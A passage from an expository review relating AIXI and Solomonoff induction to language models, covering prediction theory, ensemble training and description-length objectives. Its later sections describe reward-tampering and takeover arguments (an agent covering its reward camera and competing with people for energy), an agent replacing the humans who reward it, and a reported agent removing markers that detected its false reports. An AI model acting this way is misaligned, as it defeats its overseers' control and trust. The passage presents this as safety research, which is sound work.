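Here $h$ is the history so far, and $Q$ is the total reward the agent expects if it takes action $a$ now and then behaves as ζ predicts. AIXI's equation has a "max" at every future step, whereas Self-AIXI's has one only for the present step. When the agent picks a good action, it gains evidence that it tends to pick good actions, so it expects more reward from situations that require skill. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) suggests that people plan similarly, since they make plans without knowing what strategy they will end up following.

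An agent that predicts its own actions can choose badly if it underestimates itself. Suppose a game pays 1 for two correct moves in a row, and 0.6 for quitting at the start. The agent knows the rules but expects to choose its second move at random from two options. It values playing at 0.5 and quits, so it never learns that it would have chosen correctly. AIXI would plan both moves and play.

Catt and colleagues offered a proof that Self-AIXI's performance approaches AIXI's over time, but Kim and Lee report that the proof rests on unjustified assumptions. They repair it by making the agent occasionally act at random, as their own agent AIQI does, and by accepting performance within a small margin of the optimum. In the example, a random first move would sometimes bring the agent to the second move, where it would see itself choose well. Meulemans and colleagues add that the convergence result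 holds only if the agent's own policy is among those it considers, which reflective oracles can ensure in theory.

Chess provides some evidence that training can build the results of planning into a real network's weights. Anian Ruoss and colleagues trained transformers of up to 270 million weights to predict how Stockfish, a strong chess program, would value moves in positions from 10 million games. The networks played strongly and solved hard puzzles without searching ahead. Memorization cannot explain this, because most of the test positions were not in the training data. The networks were still weaker than Stockfish, and their training depended on Stockfish's searches.

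A network that predicts an expert's actions can also wrongly treat its own actions as evidence. Suppose a model is trained on the records of doctors who prescribe antibiotics only after a blood test shows a bacterial infection, but the records leave out the test. When the model itself prescribes antibiotics, it may assign a high probability to a bacterial infection, because every patient in its data who was prescribed antibiotics had one. The *Entropy* review calls these errors *causal delusions*. AIXI avoids them because its candidate programs take actions as inputs, so an action never counts as evidence about the environment. Pedro Ortega has proposed adding the same rule to a predictor of whole interactions, though nobody has tested the idea in practice.

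Developers can reduce the problem through reinforcement learning, in which a model acts and learns from the consequences. Training on prediction alone has worked poorly. In LMAct, a test with six interactive tasks, language models could explain how to play tic-tac-toe perfectly but still played it badly. Giving models up to a million tokens of expert examples often made no difference. The *Entropy* review reports that such failures persisted into early 2026 despite advances in reasoning and in training on human feedback. The later gains on Epoch AI's board game came from repeated play, so they do not show that imitation is now enough.

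### Theorems and conjectures about deep learning

Hutter and Legg co-wrote *From AGI to ASI*, which is cautious about claiming language models as a success for their theory. Genewein and colleagues write that pretraining can be seen as a "resource-bounded approximation of universal compression", and that Self-AIXI and AIQI show how the predictor could do most of AIXI's work. Together, these arguments give some reason to think that current methods could go very far. But the report calls them "neither complete nor conclusive", and says that practical algorithms derived from AIXI remain elusive. It compares AIXI's theory to thermodynamics, from which one cannot immediately work out how to build a modern engine. It also leaves open how far reinforcement learning, or the software that developers put around a model, does the job of AIXI's planner.

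Wan and Mei (2025) make a bolder claim in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*. They turn a trained model into a family of programs, each of which contains the model and a compressed copy of some text, and prints the text when run. The universal prior counts these programs along with all others, so their combined weight is a lower bound on the text's universal prior. They prove this bound and show that a model with a lower log loss raises it, because the compressed copy is shorter.

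Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) point out in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* that a rising lower bound can still be far too low. If a text's universal prior is $2^{-100}$ and a better model raises the bound from $2^{-1000}$ to $2^{-900}$, the bound is still too small by a factor of $2^{800}$. In a later version of their paper, Wan and Mei state as an assumption that the bound and the prior are close, which is what a sceptic would want them to prove.

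Other research tries to explain why training finds patterns that hold for new data. Suppose a universal machine runs 100-bit programs, and some function needs only 10 of those bits. The other 90 can take any value, so a program chosen at random computes this function with probability $2^{-10}$. A function that needs 20 bits has probability $2^{-20}$. Random choice among programs therefore favours simple functions, much as the universal prior does. Perhaps more settings of a network's weights also produce simple functions than complicated ones.

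*Proof idea*, an outline posted online, breaks this thought into six claims that someone might prove.

| Claim | Status according to the outline |
|---|---|
| Solomonoff induction is the best way to make such predictions | A small variation on known theorems |
| It still works well with only short programs, if the data have a short description | Probably proved already |
| It still works well with limits on time and memory, if some efficient program predicts the data | Unproved, but seems feasible |
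| The reference machine makes little difference to this limited version | Should follow from known results |
| A transformer that runs repeatedly is equivalent to a limited universal machine | Proofs exist, with minor problems |
| Bayesian learning on a transformer is a limited form of Solomonoff induction | Follows if the other five hold |

A reply to the outline disputes the last claim. If a Bayesian mixture's hypotheses include the true source of the data, the mixture's total loss exceeds the true source's by at most a fixed amount, for any starting weights above zero. Solomonoff's preference for short programs is an extra choice (the reply cites Sterkenburg). If a network's weights take a finite number of values, the bound holds but need not involve program length. If they vary continuously, the bound includes a term that grows with the amount of data and eventually exceeds the fixed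 term in which program length could appear. The reply accepts that spare bits link learning to program length in universal machines, but disputes the step from those machines to neural networks.

*Deep learning as program synthesis*, an essay from January 2026, hypothesizes more broadly that training a deep network is a tractable way of searching for programs. It says that many researchers at leading laboratories already believe something like this but rarely write it down. Its author calls it "far from finished research", so for now the hypothesis is a conjecture with suggestive evidence.

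### Measuring the distance

If "approximation" of Solomonoff induction means only a computable predictor with some bias toward simplicity, then gzip qualifies because it gives shorter codes to files with simple repetitions, and a context tree qualifies because it favors simple rules. Calling a language model an approximation in this sense tells us very little. To be informative, the claim needs a measure of how far the model is from Solomonoff induction.

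The *Entropy* review defines the amortisation gap as a network's expected extra log loss at each step compared with the exact Bayesian mixture. This gap is easy to calculate for coins but not for internet text, because nobody can list the sources in that mixture and their weights.

Zenil and colleagues avoided this problem by testing language models in a small setting where the exact mixture can be computed. They listed 177,591 programs that generate endless sequences of the digits 0, 1 and 2. Some repeat a digit or a short pattern, and the rest calculate each digit from the one or two before it. Programs with shorter descriptions get more weight, so the simplest has about 117,000 times the weight of the most complex.

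Their benchmark was a rule that predicts each digit from how often it has appeared so far, much like the counting rule inside context trees. A mixture that gives this rule a weight of 10% can never fall more than $\log_2 10$, or 3.32 bits, behind it. The researchers tested 26 language models with 0.8 billion to 35 billion parameters. After 24 digits of the sequence on which each model did worst, the best model was 4.5 bits behind the counting rule, the median model 36.5 bits and the worst 128 bits.

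However, 3.32 bits is a harsh standard, because Solomonoff induction can itself fall behind the counting rule by as many bits as it takes to write that rule as a program, which could easily be 50 or more. Whether the shortfall stops growing matters more. Over 256 digits, the three models nearest the benchmark settled at about 7 to 13 bits behind, as a universal mixture might. Three others kept falling further behind, which no mixture containing the counting rule would do indefinitely.

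The test has two other weaknesses. It ignores any probability a model gives to tokens other than the three digits, which was as much as 83% of the total for one model, and it leaves out the largest models available. Zenil and colleagues also tested whether larger models treat simple programs more like the exact mixture does. One family moved closer to the mixture with size and another moved away, and adding a space after each digit changed the pattern. They therefore found no reliable effect of scale.

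A smaller experiment in the same paper shows why low log loss is weak evidence of having found the right program. Several predictors received the first 16 bits of a sequence generated by a hidden rule and had to predict the next 64. Context tree weighting had a far lower log loss than a small transformer, yet both got about 54% of the later bits right, barely better than guessing. A mixture over explicit programs that gave shorter ones more weight got 65%. Giving equal weight to all programs that fitted the data raised the score to 75%. Searching among programs helped a great deal here, but favouring short ones did not. The transformer had only those 16 bits to learn from, so its score is little evidence about large language models.

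### What a network can compute and what training can find

Solomonoff induction includes programs of a few lines that can run for a billion steps before printing their next digit. A transformer does a fixed amount of computation in each pass, so it cannot reproduce most of these programs in a single pass, however well it is trained.

Models that reason in text are less limited. Each token they write takes another pass, and the text serves as memory, which is why *Proof idea* treats a transformer that runs repeatedly as a limited universal machine. They can still take in only a limited amount of text. Pretraining also scores single-pass predictions, so it doesn't directly teach a model to use long calculations. The objection therefore applies mainly to the pretrained predictor and less to the reasoning systems built on it.

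Training may also fail to find a short program that the network could represent. Suppose a lamp is connected to a secret set of 50 out of 100 switches, and lights when an odd number of those 50 are on. This rule has a short description, and a few hundred examples and some algebra are enough to identify the set. Gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the error, usually fails at such problems. A guess that is wrong about even one switch matches the lamp only half the time, so small changes don't show whether the guess is getting closer. *Proof idea* acknowledges the difficulty and claims only that ordinary training is a "cheap bargain bin approximation" of Bayesian learning. A trained model might still solve the puzzle by writing a program to do the algebra, but that method is quite unlike Solomonoff induction, which weighs every program.

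### A different problem from AIXI's

The founders of AIXI Labs believe that agents trained by reinforcement learning over long periods will converge towards some version of AIXI as they become more powerful. The founders say this claim needs more rigour. A commenter on their announcement argued that theorists can probably define a series of agents that converges to AIXI, but that the systems companies build will not necessarily converge to it, because AIXI solves a different problem from the one those companies face.

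AIXI treats reward as the quantity to maximise over its lifetime, whereas developers use reward to signal how a system should behave. An agent that tampered with its reward would be doing well by AIXI's standard, but its developer would consider the training a failure. Companies therefore follow pretraining with *episodic* reinforcement learning, which scores one bounded task at a time. Short episodes are easier to judge, and pretraining on human text may make the model's behaviour in new situations easier to predict. The commenter expects companies to keep using this approach as long as it successfully signals the behaviour they want, even as tasks get longer.

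A trained language model also needs no reward to operate, while AIXI's equation requires one in every cycle. Episodic training does not directly reward a model for sacrificing the present task to benefit a later one, which AIXI would do whenever it expected a net gain.

In the same discussion, a reply on behalf of AIXI Labs said that "the best known AIXI approximation is LLMs". Another said that the organisation would not advocate training language models to be more like AIXI and, if anything, would advise against it. The two statements are compatible, but the second makes sense only if today's models still differ from AIXI in important ways. The first is defensible as a claim about prediction, but so far has little support as a claim about goals.

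### What would count against the claim

The claim about prediction would fail if better models did not get closer to the exact mixture. To test this, researchers could invent a new programming language, generate sequences from short programs in it, and calculate the ideal predictions for a class of programs small enough to search completely. They could then test successive generations of models on sequences that none had seen in training. If the models' extra loss relative to the ideal predictions stayed the same across generations, or kept growing with sequence length even for the strongest models, "approximation of Solomonoff induction" would be the wrong description of what scaling achieves. Zenil and colleagues' results suggest this for some smaller models, but the results of their method would have to remain stable when the formatting changes before they could settle the question.

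Researchers could test the claim about the whole agent by offering a model a small loss in its present task in return for a larger gain in later ones. An agent close to AIXI would accept once it understood the terms. If models kept refusing as they became more capable and their training tasks became longer, they would be converging on something other than AIXI. If they began to accept without being trained to, the commenter's objection would be much weaker.

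## What is a formal design good for if it cannot be built?

Engineers may still get methods from a formal design that nobody can build, and safety researchers can use it to work out how a class of agents would fail before anyone builds one. AIXI's theory has so far been a weak guide for engineers. Q Labs, a start-up inspired by it, has trained models that learn far more than usual from a fixed amount of text, but mostly with techniques that the theory did not predict. Safety researchers have found the theory more useful, and their results include a detailed argument about when an agent would take control of its own rewards. That argument rests on six assumptions, and the AI systems of 2026 meet only some of them.

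### Learning more from less text

Q Labs runs a contest called Slowrun, in which entrants train a language model on 100 million tokens of web text with no limit on time or computing power. The model with the lowest log loss on new text wins. The result matters to developers because their computing power is growing faster than the supply of good text, and a single model stops improving after a few passes through the same text.

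Solomonoff induction averages over every explanation of the data instead of settling on one. Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *q0*, took this as a reason to spend the extra computing on a population of models. Their method has four steps:

1. Train a network for two passes through the text, making large adjustments at first and smaller ones later, and save a copy.
2. Return to large adjustments, which push the network away from the solution it had settled on, and train for two more passes. Save another copy, and continue until there are 64.
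3. From the ninth copy on, also train the network to match the probabilities that the previous copy gives.
4. Do all this twice from different random starting points. Then average the predictions of the 128 copies, giving each a share fitted to a small sample of text kept out of training.

Mandal and colleagues expressed the gain as an amount of text by looking up how many tokens nanochat, a standard reference model, needs to reach the same loss.

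| Method | Passes through the text | Log loss per token | Tokens nanochat would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight separate models, averaged | 256 | 4.40 bits | 1.0 billion |
| q0 | 256 | 4.33 bits | 1.2 billion |
| q0, larger run | 960 | 4.31 bits | 1.3 billion |

Eight separately trained models averaged together, the simplest form of the idea, therefore learn as much from 100 million tokens as nanochat learns from a billion. The larger q0 run raises this tenfold gain in data efficiency to nearly thirteenfold. q0 also uses less computing, matching the eight separate models after about 56 passes.

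These multiples make small differences in loss look large. Going from 1.0 to 1.4 billion tokens lowers nanochat's loss by only 0.11 bits, so a tiny improvement counts as a lot of text. On three question-answering tests, average accuracy rose from 64.4% for the eight separate models to 66.0% for the larger q0 run. The standard error on each test was about one percentage point, so part of that rise may be due to chance.

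Much of the tenfold gain also comes from repetition and from a larger, better-designed network, rather than from averaging. A single model that made four passes through the text reached 4.85 bits, which nanochat needs about 400 million tokens to match, so the gain without averaging was fourfold. Dividing the same four passes among four separate models and averaging them gave a much worse result, 5.32 bits.

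### Did the theory predict the gain?

Solomonoff's theory suggested the experiment but did not predict its result. Averaging networks is an old technique. In 1995 researchers were analysing why it works, and by 2017 others were saving several copies from one training run to reduce the computation it needs. Konwoo Kim and three colleagues had already used averaging in 2025 to get more from limited text when computing is plentiful.

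The averaging in q0 also works differently from Solomonoff's. Suppose two models predict two tokens. Model A gives the correct tokens probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, and model B gives them 1/8 and 1/2. Each model alone loses 1 + 3 = 4 bits. A fixed equal average gives both tokens a probability of 5/16 and loses 3.36 bits.

A Bayesian mixture starts with the same equal average. But model A predicted the first token better, so its weight rises to 4/5 just before model B predicts the second token better. The mixture gives the second token a probability of 4/5 × 1/8 + 1/5 × 1/2 = 1/5, and its losses total exactly 4 bits, the same as either model alone. It gains nothing because Bayesian updating is a method for finding the one correct hypothesis, while a fixed average allows one model's good predictions to offset another's bad ones.

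On longer texts the two methods weight the models very differently. If one model's loss is 0.01 bits per token lower than another's, then after 132,000 tokens (the size of q0's held-out sample) a Bayesian mixture favours it by a factor of $2^{1320}$. The fitted shares in q0 do not concentrate on the best performers in this way. When Mandal and colleagues kept only the eight copies with the largest shares, just two of them were among the eight with the lowest individual loss. Solomonoff's full mixture would eventually find averages like q0's too, because some of its programs compute them, but a Bayesian mixture of 128 networks would not.

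In step 3, each copy learns from the one before, whereas programs in Solomonoff induction never learn from each other. Without this step, the loss rose from 4.33 to 4.37 bits, removing more than half of q0's advantage over the eight separate models. The theory therefore gave Q Labs a reason to try a population of models, but not a way to determine when a population beats a single model or how to weight its members.

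The theory also has a more specific implication for training data. If the output of random programs can teach a network to predict in general, then training on it first should help the network learn from real data. Researchers who extended Grau-Moya's experiments found that networks trained this way learned real data faster and generalised better.

### Searching for short descriptions

A stronger form of guidance would be a training objective that leads a network towards the shortest explanation of its data. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, worked out such objectives for transformers. They used the minimum description length principle, which favours the model that keeps this total as small as possible:

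$$L = -\log_2 \alpha(h) - \log_2 p(Y \mid X, h)$$

Here $h$ is a setting of the network's weights, and $\alpha(h)$ is its prior probability. The first term is the number of bits needed to describe the model. The second is the log loss on the correct labels $Y$ for the inputs $X$.

For example, suppose one model takes 100 bits to describe and gives the correct yes-or-no label a probability of 0.9 on nine examples out of ten, and 0.1 on the rest. Another takes 300 bits to describe and always gives the correct label a probability of 1. For 300 examples, describing the model and encoding the labels takes 241 bits in total with the first model and 300 with the second, so the simpler model is preferable. For 1,000 examples the totals are 569 and 300 bits, so the more detailed model is preferable.

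The result depends on the choice of $\alpha$. If every weight takes 16 bits, a large network counts as very complex even when it computes something trivial. Shaw and colleagues proved that transformers allow a better choice. With that choice, as the network gains layers and room for input, the smallest total comes to match what a search over all programs would achieve, apart from a constant that does not depend on the data.

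The proof uses a compiler that turns programs into transformer weights. Most of the weights form a fixed interpreter, and the program is stored in learned tokens placed before the input. A 1,000-bit program therefore takes about 1,000 bits plus a constant to describe, however large the network is. The same guarantee provably holds for a version of the objective that ordinary training methods can work on.

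They tried this version on parity, the task of deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. A program of a few lines can do this for strings of any length. All three networks fitted the training examples perfectly. The last column shows their accuracy on strings of lengths not used in training, where guessing would score 50%.

| Starting weights | Objective | Bits to describe the model | Accuracy |
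|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Ordinary log loss | Not applicable | 56.4% |
| Random | Description length | 2,800,000 | 60.4% |
| Compiled from a program | Description length | 870 | 100% |

The objective worked as intended, since it scored the compiled solution as more than 3,000 times shorter than the one training found. But training never reached that compiled solution from a random start. In a smaller test, Shaw and colleagues traced part of the problem to the prior. They had designed it to group weights into a few narrow clusters of values, but during training it collapsed into a single broad cluster, so every weight took many bits to describe.

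A formal account of what to look for was therefore little help in finding it, as expected from the component argument. Shaw and colleagues also caution that the constant becomes negligible only for large, complex datasets, and that imitating a step-by-step computer wastes a transformer's ability to do many calculations at once.

### Is Solomonoff induction a useful ideal?

The philosopher Sterkenburg doubts that Solomonoff induction can guide machine learning at all. Supporters call it a gold standard that practical methods approximate more closely as computing power grows. Sterkenburg objects that *any* computable predictor counts as an approximation on some universal machine. One can design the machine to run only that predictor within given limits on program length and running time. By this standard, a program that gives every bit a probability of one half approximates Solomonoff induction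 as well as a language model does.

He also argues that an approximation loses the property that made the ideal attractive, which is that Solomonoff induction converges on every computable pattern. By Putnam's argument, no computable predictor does this. An engineer choosing between two computable predictors needs to know which will do better on the data at hand, and can't infer that from the ideal's long-run success.

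In Sterkenburg's view, even the preference for simplicity is unnecessary to the theory. Mathematicians can define the same family of universal predictors without mentioning program length, as mixtures with almost any computable set of positive starting weights, and all of them converge. That leaves only the advice to include as many hypotheses as possible, and he asks, "did we need all this math for that?"

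Sterkenburg would rather have researchers study what each method assumes and which data suit those assumptions. His example is work by Chris Mingard and colleagues, who set a network's weights at random and found that it tended to compute functions that a common compression algorithm can describe briefly. Sterkenburg finds this interesting but thinks it shows a preference for one kind of simplicity. He thinks researchers should ask when that preference helps instead of treating it as a stand-in for a universal one.

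The best available reply comes from the theorems of Shaw and colleagues, although they were not writing in response to him. They compared several practical ways of describing a network, and their results do rank approximations. Suppose the network computes a 1,000-bit program and has room for a million symbols. A developer who rounds the weights to a few values, adjusts the number of learned tokens to fit the program and uses the same weights in every layer can describe the network in about 1,020 bits, plus a constant. Without the rounding and the adjustment, the guaranteed limit on the description's length grows in proportion to the number of symbols the network has room for. If each layer also has its own weights, the limit grows with the number of layers too.

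The choice of universal machine affects this ranking only through the constant, so the ranking provides some of the guidance that Sterkenburg finds missing. But it compares worst-case limits, and nobody has shown that networks higher in the ranking generalise better. On a finite dataset, the constant could also outweigh all the other terms.

Researchers can also answer the charge of emptiness by fixing the universal machine before looking at the predictor. They can then measure the distance between the two, as Zenil and colleagues did with small programs. Sterkenburg could respond that a fixed machine is one more assumption about the data and needs a defence. He would be right, and this makes Solomonoff induction seem more like a precise language for stating a method's assumptions than a standard for all methods.

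### Exploratory engineering

Safety researchers can use a formal design without running it if it is exact enough for them to prove what the agent would do. Luke Muehlhauser and Bill Hibbard set out this idea in *Exploratory Engineering in Artificial Intelligence* (Communications of the ACM, 2014). They borrowed the term "exploratory engineering" from Drexler, who used it for the study of devices that are physically possible but that nobody can yet make. In 1959, for example, the physicist Richard Feynman worked out that the laws of physics would allow someone to write an encyclopaedia on the head of a pin. In 2007 Israeli scientists printed the Hebrew Bible on an even smaller area.

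Testing and formal verification apply to a particular existing system. Muehlhauser and Hibbard wanted results about broad classes of future agents, such as all those that learn a model of the world and maximise reward. They granted that approximating AIXI might be a poor route to human-level AI. Because the original AIXI is incomputable, they were interested in computable variants for finite environments, which researchers could already reason about exactly.

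They described several results of this kind:

- In 2011 Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau showed that some classes of AIXI-like agents would seize control of their own inputs. Muehlhauser and Hibbard compare them to the rats in experiments of the 1950s that pressed a lever to stimulate their brains' reward circuitry and neglected to eat.
- Daniel Dewey showed that an agent dependent on rewards from people would try to replace those people with a more reliable mechanism. He proposed agents that treat people's preferences as unknown and gather evidence about them.
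- Hibbard found that an agent can avoid the rats' behaviour if it knows something about its environment in advance and values states of the world, as its own model represents them, instead of a reward signal.
- Orseau and Ring showed that where the environment can alter an agent's memory, a simple agent that acts at random can outperform the most intelligent deterministic one. If something keeps resetting a deterministic agent's memory, the agent may repeat one action forever, while a random agent will sometimes try another.

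These results are a little less general than the comparison with physics suggests. Feynman's conclusion relied on laws that every physical device obeys, whereas a theorem about reward-maximising agents covers only agents with that structure. Applying the theorem to a real system therefore requires showing that the system has that structure.

### How an agent might take over its own reward

Michael Cohen, Hutter and Michael Osborne developed the most detailed argument of this kind in 2022. Cohen and Hutter explain it with an example in *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, an article in The Conversation. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that measures how good the world is. A camera points at the box, and the agent receives the number in the camera's image as its reward.

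Two hypotheses fit everything the agent has seen. One is that reward equals the number on the box, and the other is that reward equals the number the camera records. The designers want the agent to believe the first. But the agent can test which is true by holding a piece of paper marked "1" in front of the camera.

Whether the test is worthwhile depends on how far ahead the agent plans. Suppose the box always shows 0.6, and putting up the paper takes one step, during which the agent earns nothing.

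| Steps left | Gain if reward follows the camera | Loss if reward follows the box | Test if the camera hypothesis has a probability above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 0.6 | 17% |
| 1,000 | 399 | 0.6 | 0.15% |

With 1,000 steps left, the agent will run the test even if it assigns the camera hypothesis a very low probability. When it does, it sees a 1 and receives a reward of 1 while the box still shows 0.6. That refutes the box hypothesis, and from then on the agent optimizes only for what the camera sees.

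The agent can never be quite certain that the camera will keep registering a 1, because an asteroid, a cosmic ray or a person might interfere. More energy can always make the camera a little safer, so a sufficiently powerful agent would compete with people for all available energy. Cohen and Hutter conclude that people would not survive the competition.

The first part of this argument is close to a calculation, and the rest relies on judgements about what powerful agents could do. Cohen and his co-authors set out six assumptions, given here in simplified form with an assessment of the AI systems of late 2026.

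| Assumption | Do current systems meet it? |
|---|---|
| The agent forms hypotheses about its surroundings at least as well as people do | Partly: they excel in mathematics and software but are weak at open-ended research |
| It understands the value of learning and experiments when that pays | Partly: the newest models learn from practice |
| It has no strong built-in bias against the camera hypothesis | Probably: their training text describes computers, scores and graders |
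| Testing the hypotheses costs little compared with the possible gain | Often not: each training task is bounded, and deployed models normally earn no reward |
| If nothing rules an achievement out in theory, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it | More plausible for agents with access to the internet than for a chatbot |
| It can beat people in a contest for control | No public model has shown that it can win lasting control of physical resources |

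Whether the third assumption holds depends on program length. For an agent that has seen only chessboards, a world consisting of a chessboard takes far fewer bits to describe than one in which a computer on Earth simulates chess and stores the result in memory. Each extra bit halves a hypothesis's starting weight. In the example with 1,000 steps left, an agent would run the test if the camera hypothesis took 9 more bits to describe than the box hypothesis, but not if it took 10. A language model has been trained on text about computers, so the hypothesis that its score is a number stored in one takes few extra bits to describe.

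Critics object, more fundamentally, that a trained agent may not be trying to earn reward at all. Reward shapes an agent during training, but the agent may end up with a different goal, such as winning at chess. Similarly, a monk can believe that narcotics would feel better than any meditation and still refuse them because he does not want to become someone who craves them.

Cohen's answer is to imagine an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, fifty times each. It can't know in advance what counts as success, so to do well it must treat the score as evidence, work out what produces it, and then do that. This amounts to pursuing reward, whatever the agent's deeper motive. The argument seems right for agents that have to work out their goal from the reward. Language models usually get their instructions in words, so many of them can do well without considering how someone will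 score the result.

Current systems do sometimes interfere with their feedback. In the Darwin Gödel Machine experiment, an agent removed the markers used to detect its false reports, which is what Cohen and Hutter describe on a small scale. That agent emerged from repeated rounds of modification and testing, and nothing suggests that it was planning far ahead, so the behaviour can appear in systems that do not meet all six assumptions. For it to escalate into a fight over the world's energy, however, a system would have to meet the assumptions that current systems are furthest from meeting.

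The list of assumptions also helps designers, because the argument does not apply to an agent that breaks any one of them. An agent that plans only for the current short task has little to gain from the test. If an agent works in a sealed room with its operator and the task ends when anyone opens the door, it may have no way to reach the source of its reward. Designers could also keep an agent's behaviour close to a person's, since most people in its position would not hold a piece of paper in front of the camera.

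### Messy and principled AI

Researchers who accept such arguments still disagree about what to study next. In the 2010s, this question divided the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) from Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work on training networks from people's choices between video clips. Both sides expected that a powerful AI with the wrong goals would seek resources and deceive its operators, and that patching individual faults would not fix this. They disagreed about whether safety required a "principled" design, or whether anyone could make a "messy" AI safe, meaning one produced by a training process nobody fully understands.

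MIRI's strongest point was that training a system can hide its developers' confusion without resolving it. A network trained to judge which mathematical claims are true may do well, but its method for handling unproved claims is encoded somewhere in its weights, and its developers understand uncertainty about mathematics no better than before. By contrast, people can explain a move chosen by a principled algorithm, such as a chess program's look-ahead, because they can imagine reasoning the same way. MIRI's researchers saw little reason to trust a powerful system without such an explanation on tasks where nobody can check the answer.

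Christiano's strongest point was that if a safe design works much less well than an unsafe one, others will build the unsafe one. He thought safety researchers, who are a small part of the field, were unlikely to invent the most capable technology themselves. He therefore wanted a general way to turn whatever technology works best into an equally capable system that does what people want. If no such method existed, he expected the search for one to reveal a clear reason, which would help persuade developers that they needed to coordinate.

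Christiano was right about which systems people would build, since the leading ones all came from training. That doesn't settle MIRI's point, because those networks remain hard to understand. The two sides came closest to agreeing about tasks where nobody can quickly score the result. Christiano agreed that theory might be needed to explain how an agent can learn rules of reasoning that carry over to such tasks. In one possible compromise, theorists would find an algorithm that solves this problem but is far too slow to run, and others would train a network to imitate it.

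### AIXI Labs

AIXI Labs, which announced its launch in July 2026, plans something much like that compromise. It studies risks and safety measures in variants of AIXI, where it can prove things, and then aims to apply the most promising results to language-model agents and test them there. It hopes to strengthen the scientific case that superintelligence could be catastrophic and to develop safeguards that leading companies would adopt.

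Its safeguards draw on Cohen's research on cautious versions of AIXI. One such agent judges each action by the worst outcome that any sufficiently plausible hypothesis predicts, and defers to a human mentor when no action looks safe enough. In the example of the box, suppose an agent finds it plausible that its operators would permanently shut it down for covering the camera. AIXI would weigh that possibility against the likely gain, while the cautious agent would not cover the camera.

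The founders of AIXI Labs give two reasons for thinking that results about AIXI will apply to real agents. The more ambitious is that they expect powerful agents to converge towards AIXI. They admit that this claim needs more rigour, and they are unsure what path the convergence would take or how close it would come. They also list open questions, including how an agent that is part of its world should reason about improving itself, and how limits on computing affect the preference for simple hypotheses. Critics add that companies train their systems for a different problem from AIXI's.

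The other reason is Wyeth's "modest stance", which does not depend on convergence. On this view, AIXI is the simplest model rich enough to contain the problems of controlling a superintelligence. Textbook theories of reinforcement learning usually assume that an agent can recover from any mistake, so it can learn what is dangerous by trying it. Theories that assume this leave out irreversible mistakes. AIXI's environments include traps with no way out, which an agent has to avoid by generalising from what it has seen elsewhere. People would need a superintelligence to do the same.

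The modest stance is easier to defend, but it supports weaker conclusions. If a safety measure fails for AIXI, its designers should find out whether the failure depends on unlimited computing before they rely on the measure elsewhere. Success with AIXI is weaker evidence that the measure would work in a language model, whose developers have no exact description of its beliefs or goals. The founders of AIXI Labs seem to accept this. They think practical safeguards are likely to succeed only if superintelligence takes somewhat longer to arrive and the problem turns out to be fairly easy, and they warn that visible progress can lead a safety organisation to pursue the wrong things.

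Their plan therefore depends on experiments with real agents, and they say they want evidence that would have been surprising beforehand. The argument about reward suggests a suitable prediction, that agents trained on longer tasks should investigate their scoring more often. An agent with more steps left gives up less, relative to the possible gain, when it tests how its reward works. Researchers could train several copies of one model on tasks of different lengths, give each copy a harmless way to check what its score depends on, and count how often it does so. If the copies trained on longer tasks checked no more often than the others, that would be evidence against the convergence that AIXI Labs relies on.
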